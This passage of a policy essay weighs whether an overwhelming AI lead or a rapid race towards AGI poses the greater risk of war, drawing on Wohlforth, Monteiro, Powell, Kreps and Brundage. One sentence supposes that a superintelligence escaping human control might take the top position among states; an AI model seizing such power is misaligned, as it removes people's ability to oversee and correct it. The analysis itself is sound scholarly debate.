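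This is a preventive war, provoked by the weak state's attempt to escape its weakness through a sudden gain in power. The dangers of inequality and rapid change are therefore linked. Even when power is stable at the top, its unequal distribution can drive weaker states to look for something that would quickly make them safe. Advanced AI could attract a government without a sponsor for the same reason nuclear weapons do.

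In Wohlforth's view, unipolarity allowed the American interventions since 1991 but did not require them. He notes that after Korea and Vietnam the United States turned to proxy wars and covert operations, although the distribution of power had not changed. If he is right, a dominant state can learn to fight less. Monteiro doubts that restraint would bring general peace, because a dominant state that withdrew from a region would leave the powers there free to fight each other. He notes that the Kargil war between India and Pakistan began in May 1999, while the United States was busy in Kosovo, though he acknowledges that Pakistan had started planning the operation years earlier. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, he concludes that American preponderance could last in a nuclear world, but that keeping it would take both military engagement and accommodation.

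### Peace and its terms

In Powell's model, a state with a 20 percent chance of winning a war is perfectly safe if it holds 20 percent of the benefits, and a state with no chance of winning is just as safe if it holds nothing. If an order is judged only by whether wars occur in it, complete domination is as good as a fair settlement between equals.

The weak state, however, may prefer an arrangement with a one-in-four chance of war to the safe division. Suppose again that it holds half the benefits, would win one war in five, and would lose half of what is at stake by fighting. It offers the strong state 55 percent. Three times out of four the strong state accepts, and the weak state keeps 45 percent. Otherwise there is a war, and the weak state can expect 20 percent minus its costs of 50. On average it gets about 26 percent, compared with 20 percent under the safe division.

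Governments that yield to a dominant power accept a similar loss. Monteiro describes accommodation as a way to reduce the risk of conflict by giving up independence in foreign policy. He thinks this is tolerable for states that can guarantee their own survival, such as nuclear powers, but risky for the rest. A weak state that has given way depends on the dominant state's goodwill, and a new government there could demand more.

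An extreme lead in AI would make this problem much worse. Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, with one state standing above the others as a government stands above its citizens. Such a world might have no wars between states. But the other states would have only the protections the winner chose to give them, whereas citizens usually have some legal protection against their government. Rendall and colleagues add that if people lost control of a superintelligence, it might take the top position.

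The claim that rapid change threatens order more than inequality does is therefore most convincing if "order" means the absence of war. If order also means that weaker states have good reason to accept its terms, a permanent and overwhelming lead threatens it too.

### The cost of getting to supremacy

Even a state that would rule gently must first become dominant, and that kind of shift is the most likely to provoke an attack. Suppose that rivalry between two comparable nuclear powers carries a 0.5 percent chance of war each year, while one state's rise to supremacy carries a single 20 percent risk, with no risk of war once it is supreme. Pursuing supremacy then reduces the total risk only if supremacy lasts more than about 45 years. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but any case for seeking a safe inequality has to include the risk of war during the transition.

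Comparing stable inequality with rapid change also has to include the chance that the lead will not last. In 1999, Wohlforth expected no state to be able to match the United States for many decades. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* already describes the emergence of a post-unipolar system.

American dominance began with the Soviet collapse, a very fast shift in power that did not lead to war. The collapse is a strong counterexample to the idea that rapid decline usually makes a great power fight. But the Soviet Union still had its nuclear deterrent, and an American or Chinese bid for supremacy through AI might alarm the other country because it seemed to threaten that country's deterrent.

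### Moving quickly or slowly towards advanced AI

Slowing AI down would also leave governments guessing for longer about how far their rivals have got. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this long, ambiguous approach to AGI is the main danger. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other's strength and limits and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came sooner, and rivals could see it coming, they would have fewer years to misjudge each other. She also expects AGI to help governments forecast how the other side would see a sanction or blockade.

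Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see a moderate amount of each other's progress, for instance through published test results and the size of data centres. She acknowledges that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger. He says that companies under pressure cut corners. Outside testers now get between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, he reports, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. The leading developers' policies also allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and escalate before any leader understands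 what is happening, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, he notes, but an AI rivalry could change within weeks.

Some of this disagreement comes from different forecasts. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If that is right, there is no long ambiguous period left to shorten. On Kreps's timetable, a faster approach could shorten it by decades. If the ambiguous period carried a 1 percent risk of war each year, the total risk over 20 years would be about 18 percent. If racing shortened the period to four years, the total would be lower only if the annual risk stayed below about 5 percent, and Kreps's case depends on that.

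The answer also depends on what the rivals can see of each other's progress, because greater openness would calm them only if it showed that they were roughly level. Kreps's argument is strongest when two states advance together and can check that they are doing so. Brundage's is strongest when extra money cannot shorten safety testing, or when the armed forces connect AI to weapons before they understand how it fails.

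Most of the dangers Brundage describes do not require a shift in power. If the United States and China both doubled their AI capability every four months, neither would gain on the other in relative terms, and the usual motive for preventive war would be weak. Their companies could still release unsafe systems, and their automated weapons could still start a war by accident. A pause in only one country would reduce accidents there but change the balance between the two.

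A large and secure lead would give the leading state time to test its systems properly, an advantage of inequality that neither Kreps nor Brundage discusses at length. But the trailing state may respond by taking more risks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated control of nuclear weapons could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which partly automated the decision to retaliate in case an American strike killed its leaders.
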